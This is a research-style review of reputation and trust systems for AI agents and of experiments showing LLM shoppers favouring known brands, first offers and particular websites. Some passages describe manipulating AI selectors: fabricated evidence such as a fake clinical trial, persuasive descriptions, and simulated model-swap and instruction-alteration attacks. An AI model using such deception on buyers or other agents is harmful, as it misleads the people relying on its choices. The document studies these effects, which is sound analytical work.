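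Cheap ratings can also hurt honest agents, especially new ones. Suppose a newcomer has four ratings and an incumbent has 1,000, and both average 95. A single zero from a rival lowers the newcomer to 76 and the incumbent to 94.9. A long record still gives only a little protection, because 56 zeros, which cost about 15 cents on Base, would push the incumbent below 90.

Few ratings contain any sign that the reviewer ever dealt with the agent. Between 98.7% and 100% of ratings on each network had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. Xiong and colleagues also found that only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever sent anyone the kind of transfer that x402 uses. Even honest ratings are hard to average, because reviewers used the same field for scores out of five, scores out of 100 and an agent's revenue in dollars.

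### How the researchers identified Sybils

A new blockchain wallet needs the network's currency to pay transaction fees (gas), so someone has to fund it first. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's wallet back to its first funder, then to that wallet's first funder, and so on. They flagged two or more reviewers as Sybils if their trails met at the same wallet.

Some of the groups they found are hard to explain as independent customers. One operator on Base funded 80 wallets through a smart contract (a program that runs on the blockchain). Each wallet gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of them never did anything again. The main test misses this group because it ignores funding from smart contracts. It would also miss an attacker who funded each wallet from a different source, so the flagged shares could be too low.

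They could also be too high, because the test could flag strangers as one person. A cryptocurrency exchange may send withdrawals to thousands of unrelated customers from a single wallet, and the test as Xiong and colleagues describe it makes no exception for exchanges. An agent platform that pays for its users' first transactions could cause the same error.

On Base, 92.6% of ratings with proof of payment came from flagged reviewers, the same share as for ratings without evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the proof means little, because anyone can enter arbitrary data in the field. But when they traced the payment codes in 669 ratings, every code led to a real transaction, and in all but one case the money went through the escrow account of a single marketplace. The reviewers may have been cheats paying their own agents, or the marketplace may fund its customers' wallets, in which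 case the test flagged ordinary buyers.

Coordinated reviewers are not necessarily dishonest. Among agents that also had unflagged ratings, flagged ratings raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum, which fits deliberate inflation. The increase was larger for agents that offered a service and so had something to sell. On BNB Smart Chain, flagged ratings lowered scores by about nine points. Twenty wallets with a common funder wrote about three-quarters of all the ratings there, and their most common score was 70, which is low for paid praise. On Base, flagged reviewers rated more than 11,000 agents that had no registration file. Much of this activity looks like automated scripts rating agents indiscriminately.

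The flagged shares are therefore better evidence of how many reviewers have a funder in common than of how many are cheating. The same caution applies to the number of agents left without feedback after the cleaning. If the test is accurate, about 6,000 of the 173,473 registered agents, or 3.5%, still had a usable rating.

### From cheap fakes to trusted lists

Cheap fake ratings can make an honest newcomer's good score worthless. Suppose 20 of 100 new agents are good and earn perfect scores honestly, while two of the 80 bad agents get perfect scores by luck. A buyer who picks an agent with a perfect score has a 20 in 22 chance, about 91%, of getting a good one. If the other 78 bad agents each buy a perfect score for a fraction of a cent, all 100 agents have perfect scores and the buyer's chance falls to 20%, the same as choosing at random.

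Xiong and colleagues showed the first step of this argument, that fake reviews cost almost nothing and coordinated ratings are common. The loss of information follows if bad agents exploit this and buyers can't tell. RNWY's *Why AI Agents Need Watchtowers* (2026) offers some sign of that loss. It reported in February that average scores were between 98.5 and 99.4 out of 100, and it describes an agent with more than 1,500 perfect ratings, all from wallets with no earlier transactions. However, RNWY sells reputation analysis, so it benefits from alarm about fake reviews, and the later study found many lower scores on BNB Smart Chain and Base.

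Nobody has measured whether honest newcomers lose business as a result, and Xiong and colleagues leave the effects of manipulation to later work. Measuring this would require data on which agents buyers considered and which they chose. So little money is changing hands that there may not yet be enough buyers to study.

The last step, in which buyers give up on open ratings and return to lists of parties they already trust, is also an inference, but the standard pushes buyers toward such lists. It requires a buyer to name the reviewers whose ratings count, so the buyer ends up with a list of trusted reviewers instead of trusted agents. A new agent then needs a customer who is already on some buyer's list.

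Tools that developers are building on the registry often favour age as well. Quicknode's explorer for the registry gives less weight to ratings from wallets with little history, so a new agent whose first customers are also new gets less credit for good ratings. In the forum thread *ERC-8210*, the operator of a scoring service considers ignoring suspected Sybil ratings and scoring agents on the remaining data, including the age of the owner's wallet and how long ago the agent registered. This would protect agents from malicious reviews but disadvantage newcomers.

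A participant in the *ERC-8004* thread proposed labeling a score low-confidence, but not penalizing it, if it came from ten or fewer different reviewers. This is statistically sensible, but by OB-David's count nearly every agent on Ethereum would get the label, and a buyer who filtered out low-confidence agents would be left with a handful.

Some buyers already use plain allowlists. OmniClaw's developers, who make a payment tool for agents, explained in the *ERC-8004* thread that the human owner sets a list of permitted recipients and other limits, which the agent can't bypass. The tool uses the registry to check identities and reputations, but the owner's policy determines whether a payment is allowed. CryptoSlate points out that whoever runs the best filters for the registry's data could become a new gatekeeper. Unlike Cloudflare, that company would have competitors using the same public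 records, which should make it easier to replace.

Distrust of unrated agents is partly justified here, because an agent with a bad record can whitewash it by registering again for the price of gas. An old identity isn't reliable evidence either, since each identity is a token that its owner can sell, and Singh warns that the reputation goes with it. A fraudster can therefore buy a clean history. No root program reviews the sale, whereas Google may review a certificate root's change of ownership.

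Records also stay on the network where clients wrote them, so an agent that is well known on Base starts with no record on Ethereum. Among 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, Xiong and colleagues found no correlation between their scores on the two networks.

### Proposed repairs and the standard since

Xiong and colleagues recommend six changes. The first is for the standard to define a single test of whether an agent is active, and for search tools to hide agents that fail it. Of the six, this would help newcomers the most for the least effort, because a working agent can pass on its first day and most of the clutter around it would disappear from search results.

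The registry should give each tag a fixed scale and replace the plain average with a rule that no single rating can dominate, such as a median. It should also limit how much each reviewer can contribute, since one reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times. These changes would protect new agents from sabotage by a single extreme rating, though a median of four ratings is still easy to move.

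The other three concern who may influence a score. Ratings should refer to a payment or task that anyone can verify, influence should cost more as the stakes rise, and the registry should treat wallets with a common funder as one reviewer. An honest newcomer with one paying customer could then show a rating that a fake would struggle to match. But an operator can pay its own agent and recover everything except the fees, so a receipt alone is weak protection. If ratings also count for more when the reviewer has spent more, as in one version of the proposal, agents with large customers gain most. Grouping wallets by funder would also count all the honest users of a platform that pays their gas as one reviewer. Xiong and colleagues say later work should test how such designs affect new agents. Other designs, such as *AgentValve*, try to limit the influence of fake identities.

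The researchers sent their main findings to the Ethereum team behind the proposal and revised the paper after receiving its comments, which the paper does not reproduce. According to RNWY, the proposers had considered requiring proof of payment but did not want to tie the standard to one payment system. Davide Crapis, one of the proposers, suggested in February that independent "watchtowers" should test what agents claim to do and post the results as ratings. One watchtower was already checking every week whether agents could be reached. A newcomer could pass such a test without any history, but because anyone can post ratings, buyers would still have to know which watchtowers to believe.

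The feedback rules became looser before launch. In the first draft, an agent had to authorise a client before the client could leave feedback. A later draft on Ethereum's standards site kept that requirement and limited scores to between 0 and 100. The live version has neither rule. Authorisation could not have stopped an agent from approving clients it had invented, as the later draft acknowledges, and it would have let agents avoid reviews from unhappy customers. But it would have kept strangers from sabotaging a newcomer, and the limit on scores would have prevented one rating from cancelling 1,552 others.

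The core design had not changed by September, when Singh still described the standard as a draft in which any address could rate any agent and the registry calculated no score. The main addition under discussion concerns validation. 林 (2026), in *Pocket Network Foundation 聯手推 ERC-8294，強化以太坊去中心化 AI 代理驗證*, reported in June that the Pocket Network Foundation and its partners had submitted a draft called ERC-8294. It would let a buyer require several validators, run by different operators, to check an agent's work, without changing the existing registries. A new agent could then offer checked work instead of reviews, if buyers accepted the validators' findings and somebody paid for the checks.

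## Proposed reputation systems for agents and what a new agent gets from each

ERC-8004 lets almost anyone rate an agent and leaves buyers to work out which ratings to believe. Researchers have since proposed systems that rely on harder-to-fake evidence, such as payments, deposits and tests. Whose record each system keeps largely determines what a new agent starts with.

### Whose record counts

If an AI agent books a customer into the wrong hotel, a reputation system could count the mistake against the agent, the language model inside it, the operator that runs it or the developer that built it.

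| Record attached to | New agent from an established firm | New agent from a start-up | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | Starts with nothing | Starts with nothing | The operator can change what is behind the name |
| The model | Starts with the model's record | The same if it uses a well-known model, otherwise nothing | One model behaves differently under different instructions |
| The operator | Starts with the operator's record | Starts with nothing, unless an established company runs it | A careful operator can choose a bad agent |
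| The developer | Starts with the firm's record | Starts with nothing | A good firm can release a bad agent |

Attaching the record to the agent treats both firms alike, but such a record is the least reliable. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) describes an agent as a bundle of replaceable parts: a model, instructions, tools, a memory and the code that connects them. An operator can replace any of these overnight and keep the name, after which the old ratings describe a product that is no longer sold. A fraudster can also copy a trusted agent's behaviour, alter the copy and sell it to people who recognise the style. Or a fraudster's agent can do thousands of cheap jobs well in a few hours and then cheat on a large one.

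Hu and colleagues also argue that reputation cannot discipline an agent. People feel the loss from a bad rating and remember it, but a bad rating does not change a model's weights, and an operator can erase an agent's memory. They conclude that reputation is the wrong tool and that rules and monitoring should constrain agents while they act.

The argument about replaceable parts is strong against any record tied only to a name. The argument about discipline is weaker, because a bad rating only has to deter the company that collects the money. Hu and colleagues accept that this works for today's services, whose operators are identifiable, but expect it to fail as agents hire other agents and some agents run without an owner. That is a good reason to be wary of ownerless agents, but buyers can still judge the companies behind the rest.

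Judging agents by their company's record, however, favours older companies. Suppose buyers estimate success rates as in the earlier example, and a firm's existing agents have succeeded in 980 of 1,000 jobs. If its new agent inherits that record, buyers estimate its success rate at 0.978 on its first day, while a start-up's new agent gets 0.80. Suppose both agents then complete 1,000 jobs each and succeed in 95% of them. The estimate for the established firm's agent falls to 0.964 and the start-up's rises to 0.949, so buyers still prefer the established firm's agent even though the two performed equally well.

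Some inheritance is reasonable, since a firm that tested its last ten agents properly will probably test the next one. The problem is how much weight the old record keeps. If the market counted the firm's history as only ten jobs, its new agent would still start at 0.978. But after 100 jobs at 95%, the two estimates would be 0.953 and 0.936, and after 1,000 jobs they would differ by less than 0.002.

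A record attached to the model would help many start-ups, because they can rent a model that buyers already know. Hu and colleagues cite a 2025 index of AI agents in which most agents relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini. But such a record would penalise a company that trained its own model, and so protect the three leading developers from new competitors. The record would also be a poor guide to an agent's behaviour. In one experiment that Hu and colleagues cite, giving a model a persona increased the toxicity of its output up to sixfold.

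Hu and colleagues' proposal includes tying an agent's identity to its exact configuration, so that any change to the model, instructions, tools or memory triggers a new evaluation and resets the agent's reputation. Incumbents would lose their lead with every update. But an agent with a memory changes after almost every job, so if the rule were applied literally, such an agent would always be a newcomer. Hu and colleagues say they have not settled how large a change must be to count.

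Small firms would also take longer to recover from resets. In the earlier example, a good agent needed 82 flawless jobs to overtake the incumbent. An agent that does 1,000 jobs a day could complete 82 in about two hours, while one that does five a day would need more than two weeks. A small developer might therefore put off a security fix to keep its rating. Rerunning a fixed set of tests after each change would avoid this, because the number of tests wouldn't depend on how many customers the agent had.

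### When a good record is worth cashing in

*Tempting the Agent*, by Gatta and colleagues, shows when a longer record does not give an agent more to lose by cheating, although buyers usually assume it does. A good record brings in business, and an agent can either earn fees on that business or steal part of it and return under a new name. A better record raises both the fees and the amount it could steal.

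In the baseline simulations by Gatta and colleagues, an honest agent keeps 6% of the business it handles, and a cheat can keep 70% of one period's business. Suppose the most successful agent handles $10,000 a month, and coming back under a new name costs $500 and leaves the agent with $100 of business a month. Suppose also that reputations change very slowly, which is the case they solve exactly.

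| Monthly business | Value placed on next month's income | Staying honest is worth | Cheating once, then restarting honestly, is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 95% of this month's | $12,000 | $6,614 |
| $10,000 | 90% of this month's | $6,000 | $6,554 |
| $1,000 | 90% of this month's | $600 | $254 |

If agents discount the future at 90%, the agent with the long record cheats, while the small agent stays honest because it can't steal enough to cover the cost of coming back. An agent might discount this heavily if its operator expected a better product to replace it within a year. In such a market, a buyer who trusts an agent with unlimited sums because of its history takes a risk that a newcomer with a low limit doesn't pose.

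A deposit can make honesty worth more than cheating. If the successful agent had to lock up 10% of its monthly business, or $1,000, and would lose it for cheating, cheating would be worth about $5,550. Staying honest would be worth $5,900 if tying up the money cost 1% a month. But a start-up that borrows at 4% a month pays four times as much for the same deposit as a company that borrows at 1%. Gatta and colleagues also warn that very large deposits could cost honest agents more than they earn in fees.

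In this example, the market could exempt small agents because they would stay honest anyway. The exemption would be less safe if one fraudster could run 50 small agents at once. Gatta and colleagues leave that tactic for later work.

When a market gives more business to new identities, it helps honest newcomers but also reduces what a cheat loses by starting again. The same conflict led Friedman and Resnick to the idea of dues for newcomers.

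### Anduin: following the buyer's payments

*Anduin*, which researchers at the payments company Circle proposed in November 2026, replaces ratings with records of who has paid whom. It uses agents' x402 payments, which are public because they settle on blockchains. Sellers don't have to register, pay a deposit or ask for reviews.

Suppose a buyer has paid a provider, P, $10. Another customer has paid P $4 and a newcomer, N, $2. These payments form a path from the buyer through P and the other customer to N, and N's score is the smallest payment on the path, which is 2. If a third customer has paid P $1 and N $5, that path adds only 1 because the customer has paid P only $1, and N scores 3. If N has a hundred happy customers but none has ever bought from P or the buyer's other providers, N has no score for this buyer.

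The simplest version of Anduin also caps N's score at the buyer's own past spending. The cap produced so many ties that this version identified the right provider for at most 5.4% of buyers. The best version raises the cap as more customers use both providers.

The researchers collected records of 66 million payments, worth $6.1 million in total, from 162,882 buyers to 50,390 providers between March and August 2026. The median payment was one cent. To test the scores, they used 90 days of payments to predict which new provider each of 813 buyers would pay first in the following month. Anduin's top prediction was correct for 23.6% of the buyers, compared with 3.7% for a ranking by number of customers.

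Most of that improvement comes from considering only customers with similar tastes. Collaborative filtering, a standard method that here counts the customers two providers share, was right for 23.2% of buyers. Anduin's main advantage is its resistance to fraud. In a simulation, a fraudster using fake customers could rank first for all 813 buyers for $358 under collaborative filtering. The same attack cost $8,259 under Anduin, or 20% of everything those buyers had spent in the 90 days. The $8,259 figure comes from a version of Anduin that weights payments slightly differently and was right for 22.8% of buyers.

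Fraud costs more under Anduin because money that a fraudster sends between its own accounts doesn't count. To raise its score, the fraudster must have its fake customers spend real money at providers the buyer already uses. Its score provably can't exceed the amount it has spent this way, however many identities it creates.

An honest newcomer would have to pay the same price to promote itself, because the software has only payment data and can't distinguish a good start-up paying for a higher rank from a fraudster doing the same. The money goes to established providers, some of which may be the newcomer's competitors. Reaching the top 25 for all 813 buyers would cost $554, while the average provider in the data took in about $121 over the five months.

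A newcomer that attracts real customers pays nothing, and only one of those customers needs to share a provider with the buyer. A customer that spends heavily at popular providers connects the newcomer to many buyers, while a customer as new as the seller connects it to none. Giving free service to a well-connected customer doesn't help, because it leaves no payment to count.

Anduin's test covers only the 3,649 providers that had at least two customers in the 90 days, which leaves out the newcomers that need the most help. The test also counts a ranking as successful when it predicts what a buyer did next, so a ranking is not penalized for omitting an excellent new provider that buyers are ignoring.

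Two other results bear on seniority. Counting the separate days on which a customer paid gave the best predictions, at 25.5%. A provider that opened last week cannot have customers who have paid on 30 different days, so this measure would build a waiting period into the score. However, using only the last 30 days of payments predicted the right provider slightly more often than using 90 days (24.7% against 22.8%). Under the shorter history, more of the providers that buyers went on to choose had no score, so it would help a newcomer that already had customers more than one still looking for them.

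### AgentRank-UC: a score above zero

*Internet 3.0* proposes AgentRank-UC, which adapts PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages. One part of the score measures how often other agents call an agent, and the other measures how well that agent performs. Each part passes most of its weight along past calls and divides the rest among all agents regardless of history.

This division keeps a newcomer's score above zero. An agent's usage score is at least (1 − α)v, where α is the share of weight that follows past calls and v is the agent's portion of the rest. With 10,000 agents, equal portions and α at 0.85, the usual value in PageRank, the minimum score is 0.15 × 1/10,000, or 0.000015. The average score is 0.0001, so a newcomer could start with 15% of the average.

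How much that floor helps a newcomer depends on how buyers use the ranking. If buyers chose agents in proportion to their scores and placed a million jobs a day, a newcomer would get about 15 jobs a day and could complete 82 in less than a week. If buyers always picked one of the top ten, the newcomer would get no jobs.

*Internet 3.0* proposes that buyers pick partly at random, which would help new agents. In its simulation of 100 agents, a good newcomer arrived partway through and gradually climbed the ranking. But with so few agents, each one's minimum chance of being picked is 100 times higher than it would be with 10,000. More importantly, even before anyone had tried an agent, the simulated buyers had a rough estimate of its true ability, which real buyers lack, and they chose partly on that estimate.

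The newcomer climbed faster when the researchers gave it a larger portion of the starting weight. They suggest giving more to agents with certificates or verified identities. Since the portions must add up to one, this takes weight from other agents. If 1,000 certified agents shared half the starting weight, each would start with nine times the score of an uncertified agent. The certificate would be fair if it were based on a test that any developer could take at a modest price. *Internet 3.0* doesn't specify a price or an issuer.

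Its most useful feature for newcomers may be how quickly old evidence fades. The recommended half-life for a job's weight is one to seven days. With a seven-day half-life, a job from four weeks ago counts a sixteenth as much as one from today, so an incumbent's lead depends on its recent work. Fading also makes an old identity less valuable to anyone who would buy it for its history.

### AgentValve: a limit on what buyers can lose

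Anduin and AgentRank-UC help a buyer choose an agent, but neither limits what the buyer loses if the choice is wrong. *AgentValve* limits that loss by treating trust as an amount of money. Each link between two participants has a capacity, and a payment goes through only if the links from buyer to seller have enough capacity for it.

Suppose a new translation agent joins. Its developer pays a nonrefundable $20 fee, and a TrustRoot, a trusted participant chosen when the system was set up, extends $20 of capacity to the agent. A new customer then orders a $15 translation. The software transfers the $15 and reserves $15 of capacity, leaving only $5 for other work through that link until the customer responds.

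If the customer is satisfied, the reserved capacity becomes available again and the customer gains its own $15 link to the agent. Participants who trust the customer can use that link too, so each good job lets the agent take on more work. If the customer complains, the $15 of capacity is permanently lost.

Honest buyers as a group can therefore never have more money at risk with dishonest sellers at one time than the total capacity leading to those sellers. In the researchers' tests, adding 10,000 fake identities didn't raise that limit. The limit disadvantages newcomers much less than a blocklist or a minimum age does, because a buyer can try an unknown agent without deciding whether it deserves full trust.

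The design also gives a newcomer some protection from sabotage. A rival that ordered the $15 translation under a false name and then complained would have to pay the agent $15 to destroy $15 of its capacity, whereas a hostile rating on ERC-8004's cheapest network costs less than a cent.

The limit caps how much capacity a seller can use at once, not the total it uses over time. If customers don't notice a fault before the feedback deadline, the software frees the seller's capacity, and the seller can cheat the next customers. A longer deadline gives customers more time to complain, but it also ties up an honest newcomer's small capacity for longer.

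The fee is hard on small developers. To accept a $500 job through a TrustRoot, a newcomer would need $500 of capacity, so it would have to pay a $500 fee before earning anything. At a 20% profit on each sale, it would have to sell $2,500 of work to recover the money. A large company would hardly notice the fee. TrustRoots are also gatekeepers, since each has a limited budget for newcomers and a developer can't pay to get in once it runs out.

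At the Ethereum prices the researchers used, registering an agent and setting up its first link would cost about 6 to 28 cents, and processing a common payment would cost 4 to 21 cents. Those costs are reasonable for a $15 translation but far too high for the one-cent payments typical in Anduin's data, unless the system runs on a cheaper network.

A young market may not have enough trust to carry its payments. In a network of 1,055 participants built from real Ethereum transactions, 44 of 100 test payments could not go through by any route, although each was for about $12 or less. In larger simulated networks with more links, nearly all payments succeeded. Many of the early refusals would affect honest sellers, especially those with only one or two links.

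### Deposits instead of fees

A refundable deposit could protect buyers just as well as AgentValve's fee and cost honest newcomers far less. A new agent that wants to accept $500 of work at a time would lose $500 to the fee on its first day. It would get a $500 deposit back when it leaves, so if tying up money costs 2% a month, the deposit costs it $10 a month. A thief who takes $500 and disappears gains nothing either way, because it has already paid the fee or it loses the deposit.

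With deposits, somebody has to decide when an agent has cheated, which gives the customer, or whoever settles disputes, the power to take the developer's money. A large company can pay someone to contest a bad ruling over $500, but a solo developer will often give up. Under AgentValve, a complaint uses up capacity, but nobody has to rule on whether it was fair because the fee is gone either way.

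*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes combining deposits with a separate record for each kind of work. Its example is an audit of software that handles $10 million. One agent has completed 500 debugging jobs with a 92% success rate, but only ten security audits, which automatic scanners checked. A newer agent has done 50 debugging jobs and 30 audits, which experts reviewed. The system would ignore the debugging and favour the newer agent, and it would either reject the older one or require a larger deposit from it.

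Separate records help a specialist newcomer, because an incumbent can't use its record on unrelated jobs to win audit work. But the newer agent in the example already has 30 audits with expert reviews, and getting those is the hard part. If each review took four hours at $100 an hour, the 30 reviews would have cost $12,000, and Chishti and colleagues don't discuss who would have paid. They suggest that true beginners could post larger deposits, start with work in a sandbox (an isolated environment where mistakes do no damage), or complete demonstration tasks. They leave the right balance to future experiments and give no prices.

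### Tests and checks of the agent itself

Demonstration tasks are probably the best substitute for a track record when software can mark the answers, provided the marketplace uses fresh problems each time so that agents can't memorise them. Expert judgment costs far more and suits only large jobs. Paying an outsider to approve each job is also practical only for large ones. *Anduin* mentions a draft standard, ERC-8183, in which an evaluator releases each payment, and gives $1.00 as an example of a minimum charge, a hundred times the typical payment in its data.

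A test is of little use if the developer can change the agent afterwards. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) describes a way for the company receiving a request to check for such changes. The sender's organisation records the approved model, tools and instructions in the agent's identity document. Each request carries a signed report of what the agent is running, and the receiver refuses the request if the report doesn't match the document.

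In their simulated attacks, these checks stopped every swapped model and every altered set of instructions. Without them, every swapped model got through, and 27% of the attacks with altered instructions failed only because the model refused. The full set of checks added less than a thousandth of a second to each request. The checks partly answer Hu and colleagues' objection, because they tie the name to the parts. They don't show that the approved parts are any good, since the sender's own organisation approves them. If an independent tester approved them instead, a start-up could offer buyers a test result that stayed attached to the version tested.

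A small developer's main difficulty is joining the federation. The software is open source, and a new company can sign reports from its first day, but receivers accept an agent's certificate only if an organisation in their federation issued it. Eight organisations formed the federation in the simulation. Receivers would refuse a certificate from a start-up outside it, just as they would refuse a forger's.

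An existing member couldn't vouch for the start-up either. Each organisation may issue certificates only for its own agents, and Nguyen and Husain count a certificate for another organisation's agent as an attack. This restriction stops one compromised member from impersonating the others, but it also rules out the route Let's Encrypt took when IdenTrust signed its certificates. A start-up would have to persuade the federation to admit it as a full member, or let an established member run its agent as the member's own.

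## When AI agents do the choosing: known brands, popular tools and first offers

A start-up that gets its agent into a directory or a federation still has to find customers, and some of them will leave the choice to an AI model. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect people to use AI agents to find and evaluate other agents. A language model doing this can favour established names even without a reputation system, because some names appear far more often than others in its training data.

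Most experiments so far have asked models to choose among products, websites or software tools. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) studies a case closer to the market for agents. It found that the displayed identity of an AI assistant affects whether a coordinating agent lets that assistant take control of a task.

### A known name among identical products

Chu and Hou (2026) ran the most direct test of a newcomer penalty in *Incumbent Advantage*. They asked three models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash) to recommend a skincare product from a list of ten. One product was from a real brand, such as CeraVe, and the other nine were from invented brands. All ten had the same price, rating, number of reviews and ingredients, so an unbiased model would have picked the real brand about 10% of the time. The models picked it in all 670 trials.

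The AI models never chose the unknown brands. The human buyers in the eBay postcard experiment only somewhat favoured the established seller, though they did not see the old and new accounts' lots side by side.

The preference was also easy to overturn, and the models seem to use a familiar name mainly to choose between otherwise similar products. When an invented brand had clearly better specifications than the real one, the models chose the real one less than 5% of the time. Chu and Hou estimate that the models would choose an invented brand half the time if it had a rating 0.075 stars higher, a price 7.3% lower or 1.6 times as many reviews. Tests with USB cables and batteries gave similar results.

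A single shopper loses nothing by breaking a tie that way. But real newcomers rarely reach a tie, because they don't have as many reviews as the incumbent, let alone 1.6 times as many.

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) measured how much reviews matter. They built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four, and randomly varied each product's position, price, rating, number of reviews and badges. They then estimated how each feature changed the choices of Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

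Estimates from the experiment suggest that doubling the number of reviews would let a seller charge 17% more without losing sales when Gemini is choosing, 19% more with Claude and 37% more with GPT-4.1. By the same formula, a newcomer with a tenth of its rival's reviews would have to charge about 41%, 45% or 65% less, respectively, to be equally attractive, or have a rating about 0.2 stars higher with any of the three models. The figures for the newcomer are rough because a tenfold gap in reviews is larger than the moderate changes tested in the experiment.

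Some penalty for having few reviews is sensible, but 0.2 stars looks excessive. Suppose a buyer assumes that a typical product deserves 4.3 stars and gives that assumption the weight of ten reviews. The buyer would then estimate 4.55 stars for a newcomer with 50 reviews averaging 4.6, and 4.59 for an incumbent with 500 reviews and the same average. The difference is 0.04 stars, less than a quarter of the penalty the models applied.

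An "Overall Pick" badge raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model, while a "Sponsored" label lowered it to between 8% and 9%. Advertising is one of the few ways a new seller can buy attention, so the "Sponsored" label probably hurts newcomers more than established sellers, although Allouah and colleagues didn't test that.

Newcomers can improve their chances by rewriting their product descriptions. When Allouah and colleagues had an AI model do this for one seller at a time, the seller's share rose by about three to six percentage points on average, though three-quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference.

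Lying worked better in Chu and Hou's experiments, where fabricated evidence such as a fake clinical trial let an invented brand beat the known one in 73% of trials with otherwise identical products. The known brand kept only 20% of recommendations when one of the nine invented brands did this, but 94% when all nine did, because the claims no longer distinguished anyone. Invented brands that made no such claims got no recommendations once a competitor started. An honest newcomer therefore loses to the liar at first and to the incumbent once the other newcomers lie too, much as cheap fake ratings can make an honest agent's good score worthless on ERC-8004.

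### Favourite websites

Chu and Hou wrote their product lists themselves. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, had 12 models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, search the web for products, hotels and academic papers for 4,822 requests. Another model judged which of the user's requirements each result met, without seeing where the result came from. The researchers then compared results that met the same requirements, and rotated each list so that every result appeared once in every position.

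Every model favoured some websites and avoided others. All 12 favoured Walmart but only two favoured Target, a similar retailer. Ten favoured Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia.

These preferences could outweigh quality. Song and colleagues looked at pairs in which one result met one fewer requirement than the other and the model selected only one of them. When the worse result came from a favoured site and the better one from an avoided site, models typically selected the worse result 68% of the time. When the sites were reversed, they did so 2% of the time.

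The website's name itself partly explained the models' choices. The researchers swapped the website labels on two product listings and left the text unchanged. Gemini 3.7 Flash chose the same product 38.5 percentage points more often when it carried a favoured site's label, and GPT-5.6-Luna chose it 27 points more often.

Target and Expedia are both established companies, so this is evidence of a bias between names rather than a penalty for being new. Song and colleagues also showed how a model could acquire such a bias. They invented pairs of retailers and trained three small models on 5,000 choices in which one retailer of each pair had the better product 80% of the time. After training, the models chose that retailer 70% to 75% of the time when both products were equally good, up from about half.

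The models had learned a track record and kept applying it where it was no longer relevant. A reputation system does something similar, but nobody can inspect the models' record or appeal against it, and a shop that opened after the training data ended has no record.

*Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026), however, found that six models often left out large, established brands when asked only about a product category. Describing the shopper's needs in more detail sometimes brought the missing brands back. For cordless drills and hiking jackets, the models tended to favour premium brands over mass-market ones. The study found little of the popularity bias known from conventional recommender systems.

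### First place and first offer

Order effects are less clearly a problem for newcomers, since a newcomer can be listed first. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), AI shoppers picked the first option in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% when little else distinguished the products. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) reports that order significantly affected 13 of 17 models when the products were matched, but usually in favour of the second one viewed. The three models in the mock shop all preferred the top row, but GPT-4.1 preferred the left-hand column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two columns and Gemini 2.5 Flash the right-hand side.

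A seller can't do much with such varied preferences, but the store decides the order of products. If it ranks them by past sales, a model that prefers the top row adds to the incumbents' lead. If it shuffles them, newcomers are as likely as incumbents to benefit from that preference.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built mainly at Microsoft, in which AI assistants looked for restaurants or building contractors for customers, exchanged messages with the businesses' own agents, and paid for an order. In one experiment, three businesses differed only in their place in the search results or the order in which their offers arrived.

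Place in the search results hardly affected the choices of the leading models of the time, but the order of offers had a large effect. Depending on the model and the market, assistants accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time. In the least extreme result, GPT-4.1 accepted the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time when hiring a contractor.

Favoring the first offer doesn't in itself penalize newcomers, since a start-up with a fast server would beat a famous company with a slow one, whatever their records. But a business can make an offer only if the assistant contacts it, and most models contacted just a few of the businesses they found. A newcomer far down a long list will probably never get the chance to reply quickly. When Bansal and colleagues gave assistants 100 search results instead of three, the value customers received fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by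 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

### Popular tools and the developer's own services

AI agents also choose among software tools, such as weather services or translators. In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) assembled ten groups of five interchangeable tools and wrote 100 requests for each group. They ran each request five times, with a different tool listed first each time. An unbiased model would have used each tool 20% of the time.

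All seven models in the study were far from splitting their choices evenly among the tools. Blankenstein and colleagues measured the gap as the share of choices that would have to move to make the split even, and it ranged from about 25% to 37%. For example, the gap is 37% if one tool gets 57% of the requests and the other four split the rest equally.

The best predictor of a tool's popularity was how closely its description matched the request. Changing only the names had weaker and less consistent effects. This is encouraging for newcomers, who write their own descriptions, and suggests that much of the bias is sensitivity to wording. Training data also had an effect. When Blankenstein and colleagues gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, extra training on text about one tool it had almost never chosen, the tool's share rose from 0.6% to 12.8%, still below an even share.

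A description can be more persuasive to AI agents without being more informative. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), models gave checkable claims no more weight than empty praise such as "world-class". A newcomer that pays for an independent test may therefore gain no more than a rival that praises itself.

Programmers increasingly let AI agents pick the components of their software. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) recorded 2,430 picks that Anthropic's coding agent made in response to open-ended requests. According to Amplifying's *Tech Directory*, which lists the results, the agent chose Stripe in 64 of 70 picks for payments and GitHub Actions in 152 of 162 for automated testing and release. Amplifying sells this kind of analysis. The picks also can't show whether Stripe was the best choice each time.

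Ong and Vikati found that the agent's most common single answer across the whole study was to write its own solution, which excludes both incumbents and start-ups. That answer appeared in 12 of the 20 categories. Amplifying describes Sonnet 4.5 as favouring established tools and the later Opus 4.6 as favouring newer ones, so training does not inevitably produce a preference for established tools.

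A coding agent may be right to pick the popular option because it makes fewer mistakes with it. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025) found that models wrote working code more often in mainstream languages and frameworks than in niche or new ones. This helps the user but puts new frameworks at a disadvantage regardless of their quality. The disadvantage could last, since fewer users means less code for the next model to learn from. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) argues that such a feedback loop may develop but doesn't measure one.

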